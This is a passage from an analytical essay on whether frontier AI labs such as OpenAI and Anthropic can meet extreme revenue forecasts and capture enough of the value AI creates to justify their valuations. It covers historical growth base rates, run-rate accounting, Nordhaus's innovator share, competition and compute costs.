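A forecaster can adjust the estimate for a lab away from the base rate if past cases show how often the same evidence preceded success. The usual mistake is to count the evidence twice. A reference class of late-stage companies already accounts for a lab's customers and large sales, so only sales that are unusual for that class should move the estimate further. If the share price already reflects Anthropic's strong sales, they may show that it is an excellent company without showing that its shares will return 10x.

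Gee reduces the dispute to whether the history of public companies applies to the labs at all, and argues that if AI does transform the economy, today's valuations could turn out to be cheap. A forecaster doesn't have to decide in advance whether that history applies, because predictions based on it can be tested. No company of similar size in the American record has increased its sales as fast as OpenAI forecast. If a lab does so, that is a good reason to give this reference class less weight, and a much stronger one than a lab's or an investor's belief that the lab is different.

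## Revenue growth: the historical base rate and what OpenAI and Anthropic did

In autumn 2025, OpenAI forecast that its sales would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029. That is a 39-fold increase, or 108% a year for five years. Forecasters can compare this growth with historical sales data, which are much better than the data on venture returns because listed companies must publish their sales whether they do well or badly.

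Mauboussin and Callahan looked at five-year periods between 1950 and 2024 in which a listed American company started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars. They found 18,897 such periods, from 2,229 companies. Sales grew by 7.0% a year on average, and no company reached 108% a year.

The firm-periods overlap. A company with $3 billion in sales in 2001 and $3.2 billion in 2002 contributes one period from 2001 to 2006 and another from 2002 to 2007, which share four years. The average company appears between eight and nine times, so there are far fewer than 18,897 independent cases. The data probably also leave out companies that collapsed or were acquired within the five years, since they would have no final sales figure. Leaving them out would make past growth look somewhat better than it was.

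### Why 9.5 standard deviations is not a probability

The growth rates had a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points, which puts OpenAI's forecast about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. If growth rates followed a bell curve, the chance of a result that high would be about 1 in 10²¹.

Mauboussin and Callahan point out in a note that growth rates don't follow a bell curve. About one firm-period in a thousand, or roughly 19 cases, had growth of 55% to 60% a year. A bell curve with the same average and standard deviation predicts 0.05 cases. The curve therefore underestimates how often firms grow this fast, five standard deviations above the average, by a factor of several hundred. Nobody has data to show how wrong it is at 9.5 standard deviations.

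The probability depends heavily on the units used for growth. If growth is measured in logarithms, as in Cochrane's model of venture returns, the same forecast lies only about 6.7 standard deviations above the average. The bell curve then gives a chance of about 1 in 100 billion, which is ten billion times the chance it gives at 9.5 standard deviations. The figure of 9.5 is a fair description of how far the forecast lies outside ordinary experience, but it can't be converted into odds.

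### From no past cases to a starting probability

Counting cases is safer, but here the count is zero. Mauboussin and Callahan mention a rule for this situation, 1 ÷ (N + 2), which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Using the rule requires deciding what to count in N.

If N counts firm-periods, the starting probability is 1 ÷ 18,899, or 0.0053%. This is too low because it treats overlapping periods as separate trials. If N counts companies, the probability is 1 ÷ 2,231, or 0.045%, more than eight times as high. That is probably too high, since a company that stayed in the size range for twenty years had more than one real chance to grow rapidly.

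A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Both probabilities start at odds of 1 to N + 1, so raising either one to 50% takes evidence that is N + 1 times as common among companies that succeed as among those that don't. The last column of the table shows the effect of weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The bottom row uses a smaller sample of software companies from the same researchers.

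| What N counts | N | Starting probability | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% | Probability after a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-periods | 18,897 | 0.0053% | 18,898 | 5% |
| Companies | 2,229 | 0.045% | 2,230 | 31% |
| Software firm-periods only | 350 | 0.28% | 351 | 74% |

A ratio of 1,000 is very strong evidence, but a company's early sales might provide it. OpenAI's sales rose to $13.1 billion in 2025, about 3.5 times the year before. To use invented frequencies, suppose half the companies that grow 39-fold in five years have a first year like that, and one in 2,000 other companies does. The ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.0005, or 1,000. Other companies have grown that fast in a year, mostly through an acquisition or a cyclical rebound, but Mauboussin and Callahan don't count how many.

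A second, independent piece of evidence with a ratio of 20 would raise the firm-period estimate from 5% to just over 50%. But independent evidence is hard to find. Rapid growth in users and sales and large new customer contracts overlap, so multiplying their ratios would count some of the same evidence several times.

The software row looks the most favourable only because it has the fewest cases. None of the 350 succeeded either.

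The starting date is also a problem, because OpenAI already expected about $13 billion in sales for 2025 when it made the forecast, so one of the five years had nearly happened. The uncertain part was an 11-fold rise in four years, or about 83% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan therefore start again from 2025 and use OpenAI's forecast of $200 billion for 2030, which requires growth of 72.7% a year. None of the almost 3,700 firm-periods that began with $10 billion to $15 billion in sales matched that rate, nor did any of the more than 16,400 that began with at least $6.5 billion. A forecaster who starts from 2025 should give that year's growth much less weight, because that growth put OpenAI in the larger size class.

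### Inflation, industry and new technology

OpenAI soon raised its revenue forecasts to $184 billion in 2029 and $284 billion in 2030. Reaching the 2030 figure requires growth of 85% a year from 2025. *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026), a follow-up published in May, answered three objections readers had raised to the first paper.

Adjusting for inflation lowers average growth in the updated sample from 6.9% to 3.7% a year, but OpenAI's forecast remains about as far outside the historical record as before.

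Other readers wanted a comparison with technology companies only. Software companies grew more slowly on average than the full sample, at 5.4% a year, but their growth varied more, with a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points. Mauboussin and Callahan correctly point out that no part of the sample can contain a faster-growing company than the whole. They also attribute the wish to narrow the sample to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. This seems unfair, because someone who narrows the sample is asking how often software companies grow this fast, and that can easily be more often than companies in general do. The greater variation among software companies makes a higher rate of extreme growth quite plausible, but no company in the sample grew this fast, so the data can't settle it.

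Mauboussin and Callahan argue that the 75 years of data already include the integrated circuit and the commercial internet. This is their reply to the most serious objection, that the past is no guide because AI is a new kind of technology. AOL came closest, with sales that grew by 103% a year from 1997 to 2001, but it did so by merging with Time Warner, whose sales were more than five times as large. Most of the 25 fastest cases also grew mainly through mergers and acquisitions, so the record of companies that grew by selling more is even less encouraging for OpenAI.

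But growth rates have varied by decade. Average revenue growth after inflation was 7.5% a year in the 1960s and 2.4% in the 2010s, and about half of the 25 fastest cases occurred in the 1990s. Companies that rely on software, brands and other intangible assets have grown faster and less predictably than other companies, and they are a growing share of the economy. Frontier labs only partly fit that description because they also need huge data centres.

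### From $10 billion to $100 billion

Another test is how long very large companies took to grow tenfold. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that seven American companies in the past fifty years had gone from about $10 billion in annual revenue to $100 billion within a decade, not counting growth that came mainly from mergers. Tesla and Meta took seven years; NVIDIA, Apple and Amazon took eight; Walmart took nine; and Google took ten. OpenAI was then planning to do it in about three, growing from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028.

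Epoch AI had no complete database of company revenue. It asked several AI models and checked some of their answers by hand, so it could have missed a case. It also found ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which took five years. Mauboussin and Callahan's sample covers only listed American companies, so it excludes ByteDance, which is neither. It would also have excluded OpenAI, which isn't listed.

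The seven-year record doesn't show how uneven growth can be. Most of NVIDIA's growth came in two consecutive years, when its revenue slightly more than doubled each year from a starting point of about $28 billion. Epoch AI found only two other companies with over $10 billion in revenue that had more than doubled it in a year: Gilead Sciences, with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy, with a jump in natural gas prices. Both companies' revenue levelled off and then fell over the next two years.

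Epoch AI also made a rough inside-view estimate. If AI made workers 10% more productive at tasks they can do remotely, if those tasks were 20% of a $110 trillion world economy, and if OpenAI captured 10% of the gain, its revenue would be about $220 billion. That would be enough to meet the 2029 forecast, but the two 10% figures are guesses, and halving both would leave $55 billion.

### What the labs' sales did

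Most reported figures for the labs are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's run rate had grown 3.2-fold a year, from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown increasingly fast. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, it tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first seven or eight months of 2026.

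The table lists their figures alongside later ones. Some of the OpenAI figures are approximate because they come from subtracting Anthropic's run rate from the combined total.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | $5.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $9 billion | $21 billion | $30 billion |
| End of March 2026 | About $30 billion | About $25 billion | $55 billion |
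| July to August 2026 | $65 billion | Over $40 billion | $105 billion |
| September 2026 | $68 billion (third quarter × 4) | Almost $50 billion | About $118 billion |
| End of November 2026 | No figure | About $50 billion | No figure |

Anthropic's listing has produced firmer revenue figures. In mid-October the company told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). The amended prospectus in November put it at $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier (Anadolu Ajansı, *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti*). Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, about half of what the summer's run rates might suggest, because when sales grow this fast, a run rate is always far higher than what a company took in over the past year.

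Growth has slowed at both labs. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year. But the third quarter's annualized revenue is only slightly more than the $65 billion run rate reported for the end of July, so most of the quarter's growth had probably happened by then.

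*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had expected. The 3.2-fold trend, extended from August 2025, reaches about $50 billion at the end of September 2026, almost exactly OpenAI's figure, and $61 billion at the end of November, which gives a similar shortfall. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

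Two flat months are not much evidence of a lasting slowdown. The report attributes them partly to a poor reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Customers who dislike one lab's model can buy from another, so sales of AI as a whole could be rising quickly while OpenAI's are flat. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic had a similar problem over the summer and that its growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter.

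You and Bye give two possible explanations for the surge of early 2026. It may have been a single jump after coding agents became good enough for everyday work in late 2025. OpenAI had a similar jump in 2023, when ChatGPT helped it grow more than tenfold, before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each improvement in the models may open up new uses and start another wave of adoption. The autumn figures fit the first explanation better, but they could also reflect a pause between waves.

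### Two ways to count the same sale

In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion. The figures differed because investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's and the two labs record sales through cloud companies differently, not because OpenAI had lost customers.

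Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 in revenue and $20 in expenses. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, which would be $80. Both methods leave the lab with $80 and comply with American accounting rules. The choice between them depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

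The $70 billion was an estimate of OpenAI's run rate under Anthropic's method. By that method, the two labs were about the same size in September, with OpenAI at $70 billion and Anthropic at $68 billion, while the unadjusted figures put Anthropic more than a third ahead. Comparing September's $70 billion with November's $50 billion would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's run rate fell 29%. The combined $118 billion in the table mixes the two methods, and would be about $138 billion if both labs used Anthropic's.

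Companies also have some discretion in how they calculate run rates. OpenAI reportedly adds subscription revenue for a period to a projection of how much customers will use its other products over a year (Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). The company declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate.

### What OpenAI still needs

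OpenAI's revenue has to grow 2.9-fold, from $50 billion to $145 billion, which is 43% a year over three years. But the forecast is for revenue during the whole of 2029, and the middle of that year is only 31 months after the end of November 2026. Growing 2.9-fold in 31 months requires about 51% a year.

| Starting point | Growth needed for $145 billion in 2029 | Growth needed for $184 billion in 2029 |
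|---|---|---|
| 2024 sales of $3.7 billion | 108% a year | 118% a year |
| 2025 sales of $13.1 billion | 82% a year | 94% a year |
| Run rate of $50 billion, November 2026 | 43% to 51% a year | 54% to 66% a year |

The original forecast is now much easier to believe. In 2024, it required faster growth than any company in the American record had achieved. It now requires slower growth than NVIDIA achieved when its revenue more than quadrupled in two years from about $28 billion. But NVIDIA is only one precedent, and it started from a smaller base. The required growth rate would also rise quickly if OpenAI's sales stalled. If its run rate were still $50 billion in November 2027, it would need to grow by about 96% a year from then on to meet the forecast.

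Only the early part of the forecast can be checked so far. At a steady 108% a year, sales would have been $7.7 billion in 2025 and about $16 billion in 2026. OpenAI had sales of $13.1 billion in 2025, and its run rate passed $16 billion before 2026 began. It is also ahead of the plan that Epoch AI examined, which had sales of about $30 billion in 2026. Its run rate climbed from $21 billion to $50 billion, which implies sales of very roughly $35 billion for the year. But the base rate concerns five years of growth, and no five-year period that starts with either lab at $2 billion to $5 billion in sales has ended. Gilead and Cheniere also looked like exceptions after their best year, but not over the full five years.

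Anthropic has grown faster than OpenAI. Its 2025 sales were probably between $3.9 billion and $4.8 billion, judging by its nine-month revenue and a run rate that reached $9 billion only at the end of the year. If the last quarter of 2026 is no better than the third, its 2026 sales will be about $50 billion, at least ten times as much. Even if sales then stayed flat until 2030, Anthropic would have grown by at least 60% a year from 2025 to 2030. Only about one firm-period in a thousand fell even in the 55% to 60% band. To match the 108% annual growth that OpenAI forecast, Anthropic would need sales of roughly $150 billion to $190 billion in 2030. Anthropic's accounting method makes its sales look somewhat higher relative to OpenAI's, but it can't explain a tenfold rise.

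### How the forecasters did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened and found that most were too low. The general public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) did worst. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

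Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the labs had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme when it came out, projected $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that very advanced AI might arrive by 2030, also made forecasts and later scored them. The only one that may prove too high was the revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the frontier labs by the end of 2026. The two clear misses were both too low. In one of them, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

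This is good evidence that informed people underestimated AI, but weaker evidence against base rates. The superforecasters predicted $90 billion, three times the labs' combined run rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026. Average growth for companies of this size would have raised that run rate to only about $32 billion, so the superforecasters gave the historical average very little weight and were still too low. Todd's own early forecasts were also too low, which Todd attributes largely to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent acceleration would last. Those forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one before it. Todd doesn't explain the superforecasters' error, but they may have made a similar compromise.

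The scores are also closely connected, so several misses in the same direction may amount to little more than one mistake. Revenue, mathematical ability and coding ability all rose because the models improved faster than expected, and a forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have been too low on all three.

### How much this counts against the base rate

People study OpenAI and Anthropic because they grew so fast, so their growth before the autumn of 2025 is weak evidence that the historical base rate was too low. That selection effect does not apply to their growth since then. The press had reported OpenAI's target, Mauboussin and Callahan had compared it with the historical record by February, and sales could still have fallen short. OpenAI's rise from $13 billion to $50 billion is therefore a fair but limited test of the base rate.

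The objection that the two labs are related is harder to answer. About 370 firm-periods joined the American record between the first paper and the second, or roughly 1,800 over five years at that pace. If each had a 1 in 18,899 chance of growing by 108% a year, the chance of at least one success in those five years would be 9%, and the chance of at least two would be 0.4%. Two independent successes would be strong evidence that the rate was too low. But former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the two labs sell similar products to similar customers during the same boom. If the boom explains both successes, they are closer to a single event, and 9% is the relevant figure. Fast growers also clustered in the 1990s, which suggests that extreme growth tends to occur in groups.

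If OpenAI reached its target and joined the list of 2,229 companies, the base rate for the next company would still be low. The smoothing rule would count one real success as well as the imaginary one, which would raise the base rate from 0.045% to 0.09%. If both labs succeeded, it would be about 0.13%. Raising the next company's chance of growing 108% a year to 50% would still take evidence hundreds of times as common among companies that succeed as among those that don't.

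Someone who treats AI developers as a separate class would update much more, but would also have to count the other developers. Every other company devoted mainly to developing models had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye, which leaves two of the twenty prominent developers counted earlier with very large sales.

A better test of the method would collect every company that forecast extreme growth, including those that had not yet achieved it. Mauboussin and Callahan's first paper includes one such case, Oracle, which forecast that its cloud business would grow 75% a year, from $10 billion in the year to May 2025 to $166 billion five years later. No American company that started with at least $5.6 billion in sales has grown that fast. Oracle's forecast is based on signed contracts, but OpenAI is one of its partners in building data centres, so this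 case is not fully independent of the other two.

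## How much of the value AI creates its developers keep

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in the offering, and they opened on the Nasdaq at $111.50 (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). With about 18 billion fully diluted shares, the jump added roughly $510 billion to the company's valuation, and about half of that gain disappeared by the close. The value customers got from Claude had not increased since the day before. A valuation is a forecast of how much value a lab will capture, and nobody can check it until the lab's profits are known.

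### Working backwards from a valuation

Four numbers connect the value that users get from AI in a year to the value of the lab:

valuation = value to users × share they pay the lab × profit margin × multiple of profit

The multiple of profit is the price investors pay for each dollar of annual profit. It is separate from the return multiple.

Suppose a lab is worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its listing.

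1. If investors pay 25 times annual profit, they expect $60 billion a year in profit after tax.
2. If the lab keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, it needs $200 billion a year in revenue.
3. If users pay the lab a tenth of what AI is worth to them, its models must create $2 trillion a year in value.

The lab keeps $60 billion of the $2 trillion in value it creates, or 3%. That $2 trillion is about 1.7% of gross world product. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation would require nearly $1.7 trillion more in created value.

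A multiple of 25 and a margin of 30% would be normal for a large, successful technology company. The one-tenth share is a guess, as it was in Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's future revenue. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, then all three together.

| Assumption changed | Annual profit | Annual revenue | Annual value to users | Value capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 billion | $200 billion | $2 trillion | 3% |
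| 15 times profit | $100 billion | $333 billion | $3.3 trillion | 3% |
| 40 times profit | $37.5 billion | $125 billion | $1.25 trillion | 3% |
| 15% margin | $60 billion | $400 billion | $4 trillion | 1.5% |
| 45% margin | $60 billion | $133 billion | $1.3 trillion | 4.5% |
| Users pay 5% | $60 billion | $200 billion | $4 trillion | 1.5% |
| Users pay 30% | $60 billion | $200 billion | $667 billion | 9% |
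| All three low | $100 billion | $667 billion | $13.3 trillion | 0.75% |
| All three high | $37.5 billion | $83 billion | $278 billion | 13.5% |

Every row describes a lab worth $1.5 trillion, but the value its users receive varies by a factor of 48. We can therefore infer very little about how useful AI will be from the share price alone. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) also works backwards from the labs' valuations to the cash flows they require. It found that public documents lack the projections needed to value each line of business separately, so it too had to rely on assumptions.

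The table also assumes the profits arrive now. If investors want a 10% annual return and have to wait five years without dividends, the lab must be worth $2.4 trillion by then. That raises the required profit to $97 billion, the revenue to $322 billion and the value to users to $3.2 trillion.

### Nordhaus's 2%

The best-known estimate of how much innovators keep comes from the economist William Nordhaus. When an innovation makes production cheaper, the gain can go to customers as lower prices or to the innovator as higher profit. Nordhaus called the innovator's share Schumpeterian profits, meaning profits above the normal return for investing money and taking risks. He estimated the split using American business data from 1948 to 2001.

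NBER's summary of the study, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), describes a model with three inputs: how fast innovation raises productivity, what share of the benefit the innovator keeps in the first year, and how fast the extra profit then erodes. Profits erode because patents expire, rivals copy the idea, and better products appear. Nordhaus put the first-year share at 7% and the erosion at 20% a year, and concluded that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total benefit.

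A simplified version shows how 7% becomes 2.2%. Suppose an innovation produces the same benefit every year forever. The innovator keeps a share a in the first year, that share shrinks at a rate λ, and future gains are discounted at a rate r. Then

share of the total benefit kept = a × r ÷ (r + λ)

If an innovator at first captures 7% of the value it creates (a) and its extra profit erodes by 20% a year (λ), then at a discount rate of about 9% it keeps 2.2% of the total present value. The share is lower than 7% because customers go on benefiting long after the innovator has lost the extra profit.

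This makes the profit multiple of 25 in the worked case look generous. A profit that erodes by 20% a year, discounted at 9%, is worth about 3.4 times its first-year amount (1 ÷ 0.29). At that multiple, a $1.5 trillion lab would need $435 billion in annual profit. A lab can replace the fading profit from one model with profit from the next, so 3.4 is too low for a whole company. But anyone paying 25 times profit is betting that the lab will keep doing this for decades.

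Nordhaus applied the estimate to the dot-com boom. The value of internet, computer and telecoms companies rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. Investors could justify that rise if those companies kept 90% of the benefit from faster productivity growth. At the historical rate, the same growth justified a rise of only about $400 billion, so investors could have been right about the technology and still overestimated the rise in the companies' value by a factor of 15.

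One reason not to apply 2.2% directly to OpenAI or Anthropic is that an average can hide very different cases. If 95 innovators keep 1% of the value they create and five keep 25%, and their innovations are equally valuable, the average is 2.2%, though none of them keeps that share. Drug companies with strong patents keep much more than weather forecasters, whose knowledge is public. A leading AI lab could also keep far more than the average.

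The 2.2% also leaves out ordinary profit. If the lab in the worked case had $300 billion invested and a normal return was 10%, half of its $60 billion would be ordinary profit, so by Nordhaus's measure it would capture 1.5%, not 3%. The 3% is for a single year, so the closer historical comparison is the first-year 7%.

Looking only at winners overstates how much developers keep. ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026) cites Nordhaus's figure and points out that profits on successes must also pay for failures. For example, only 13.8% of drugs that enter clinical trials are approved. Investors in AI developers as a group earn the winners' profits minus the money lost on the others.

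### Similar models and cheap alternatives

The strongest reason to expect developers to keep little of the value is that customers can buy a similar model elsewhere. The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that a business can switch models by changing a setting. A company gains nothing from using the same model as other companies, whereas people stay on Facebook because their friends are there.

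Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit prices further. Suppose an open model saves an insurer $900,000 a year and costs $50,000 to run, for a net gain of $850,000. A frontier model saves $1 million. The insurer will pay at most $150,000 for the frontier model, or 15% of the benefit, because above that price the open model is the better deal. If the open model saved only $500,000, the lab could charge up to $550,000. What a lab can charge therefore depends much more on its lead over open models than on how useful AI is overall.

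As evidence of a price ceiling, Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open model priced at $1.15 per million output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces), with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. But many customers were willing to pay about 22 times as much for a better model, so the ceiling was not very low. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and argues that open models push prices down towards the cost of running a model, leaving the labs unable to recover their enormous fixed costs. That is a real danger, but labs with large sales at prices like Opus's had not reached that point.

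Labs can also make switching harder. A company may have spent months testing one model, writing instructions for it and connecting it to its records, so switching can take much more work than changing a setting. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after counting those who left. This is good evidence that customers find Claude useful, but weaker evidence that they are stuck with it, since a customer can increase its spending at several labs at once.

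Many companies use models from several developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from different developers. Developers have also published more than 150,000 adapted versions of the open Qwen models, and shared resources like these reduce the work of moving to a competitor. But the knowledge a customer builds up privately around one model is still hard to transfer.

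Limited competition may also keep prices up. Garicano and Saa-Requejo themselves note that Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up with the leading labs despite almost unlimited resources. If only three or four companies can build the best models, customers who need them have few alternatives. The labs would still have to avoid a price war, and OpenAI was cutting prices aggressively in autumn 2026.

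### Scarce computing power

Labs need chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes chips for NVIDIA and others. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a projection that AI chips will take up 60% of the output of TSMC's most important advanced production line in 2026 and 90% in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. They expect much of the profit from AI to go to TSMC, NVIDIA and memory chip makers, which are harder to replace than any one lab.

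Others reply that a shortage of computing can help labs that bought it early. Suppose an hour of computing costs $2 under an old contract and $5 on the open market, and customers pay $6 for what it produces. A lab with the old contract keeps $4, while a lab without one keeps $1. New competitors also struggle to enter because they pay the higher price or cannot get enough chips.

But suppliers can ask for more when their contracts run out. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think NVIDIA and TSMC currently charge less than they could because they want the market to grow. If so, part of the labs' margin exists only because these suppliers haven't yet raised their prices. A lab that designs its own chips or builds its own data centres might keep more, but it would have to invest far more, and some of its extra profit would be an ordinary return on that investment.

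### Moving into applications

An AI developer that sells only access to its model may get a small part of the value customers create with it. If the model helps a company develop a successful drug, the AI developer could receive a few million dollars in usage fees. Under a different contract, it could receive royalties or a stake in the drug. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* uses this example to argue that the AI developer's share depends on who controls the other things needed to bring a product to market, such as laboratories, patents and sales teams.

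Labs have started selling more finished products, including coding agents. OpenAI also began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were on track to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is only about 2% of OpenAI's revenue run rate, but it lets the company earn money from users who don't pay.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that labs can take over most applications, because a lack of intelligence rarely holds an organization back. A tax authority can use AI to find suspicious returns, but it must still justify every decision in law and handle appeals, and a slightly better model helps little with that. They expect the gains to go to organizations that can redesign their work. That may be true of tax authorities and hospitals, but it is less convincing for software, where customers have paid heavily for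 better models.

A lab can profit from applications it doesn't own. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which companies adapt one lab's model and sell the result. The lab always earns more when these companies compete harder on quality, because they buy more of its services. Harder price competition can reduce the lab's earnings, because the companies may then spend less on adapting the model. Since the market has only one lab, the analysis leaves out competition between labs, which matters most here.

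### Short-lived models and lasting leads

A frontier model can lose its advantage within months, and its developer must then pay for another. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They compare the labs with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but by 1980 EMI needed rescuing because it had spent its scanner revenue trying to stay ahead.

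Those who expect developers to keep much of the value think automated research could end this cycle in the leader's favour. A better model would do more of the work of building the next one, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. Mowshowitz reads this as the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company also warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this. According to Rijo, Anthropic added in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

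Faster research makes a lead more valuable only if competitors cannot speed up their research too. If several labs automate their research at about the same time, with similar chips and data, they may all end up with equally good models. They would then have to compete on price, and customers would get most of the gains from a technology far more useful than today's. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that self-improvement could favour the labs, especially in coding, where a lab can learn from how people use its product. They think this is less likely where customers keep their data to themselves.

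How much of the value AI creates its developers will keep is probably the most important disagreement for a forecaster, who can't settle it using past profit margins. A very high chance of transformative AI doesn't by itself imply a high chance of large profits for its developers.

### An early case: GPT-5

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates what OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025. OpenAI does not publish costs for individual models, so the estimate covers all the company's products over those four months.

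| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing to run the models | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Staff, apart from research and development | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

The gross margin, which subtracts only the cost of running the models, was about 30%. After other operating costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, but it made a loss once it paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under an agreement between them. The $2 billion gross profit also didn't cover the $5 billion spent on research. At the same rate, covering that spending would have taken ten months, but GPT-5 lasted only four, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

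The $5 billion figure is rough. Leaving out earlier research that GPT-5 relied on makes the model look better, while including work that helped later models makes it look worse. Serving users who paid nothing accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's running costs. In 2025 the company spent about $4.5 billion serving paying users and had $13.1 billion in revenue. Counting only the cost of serving those users would give a gross margin of about 66%, which is normal for a software company. A lab can therefore charge paying customers well above cost and still have a low margin overall.

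Sevilla and colleagues thought labs could well become profitable through advertising, business customers or cheaper ways of running models. Newer accounts from both labs show how far they had got towards profit by autumn 2026.

### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

In its October prospectus, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Of that loss, $72.4 billion came from revaluing its convertible notes (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

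Suppose a company borrows $1,000 and lets the lender take 100 shares instead of repayment. If each share rises from $10 to $50, the company owes shares worth $5,000. Accounting rules require it to record a $4,000 loss, although it has paid nobody. The loss reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, because the exchange will dilute them. But it comes from the rise in the company's value and doesn't depend on whether customers pay enough to cover costs.

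Anthropic's operating loss, which leaves out such revaluations, was $693 million. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion, which is very different from what the finances of a company that had just burned through $80 billion would look like.

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, although revenue kept growing. Rijo quotes Anthropic as attributing this to $5 billion of computing bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

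Anthropic's own adjusted margin, which also leaves out stock-based pay, was 15%, down from 19%. That pay is a cost to shareholders, so 8% is the better figure for value capture. Four quarters like this would produce about $5.7 billion in profit before interest and tax. The $1.5 trillion valuation is about 260 times that, so investors were paying mostly for profits Anthropic had yet to earn.

Even so, an operating profit before the donation charges is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition has already removed the labs' profits. The 8% remained after the costs of research and expensive short-term computing. It also shows how much of the revenue goes to suppliers when chips are scarce.

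### $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic has tried to reduce its computing costs by signing long contracts. It left their total cost blank in its October prospectus, and Mowshowitz estimated it at roughly $800 billion. The November amendment listed $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud service.

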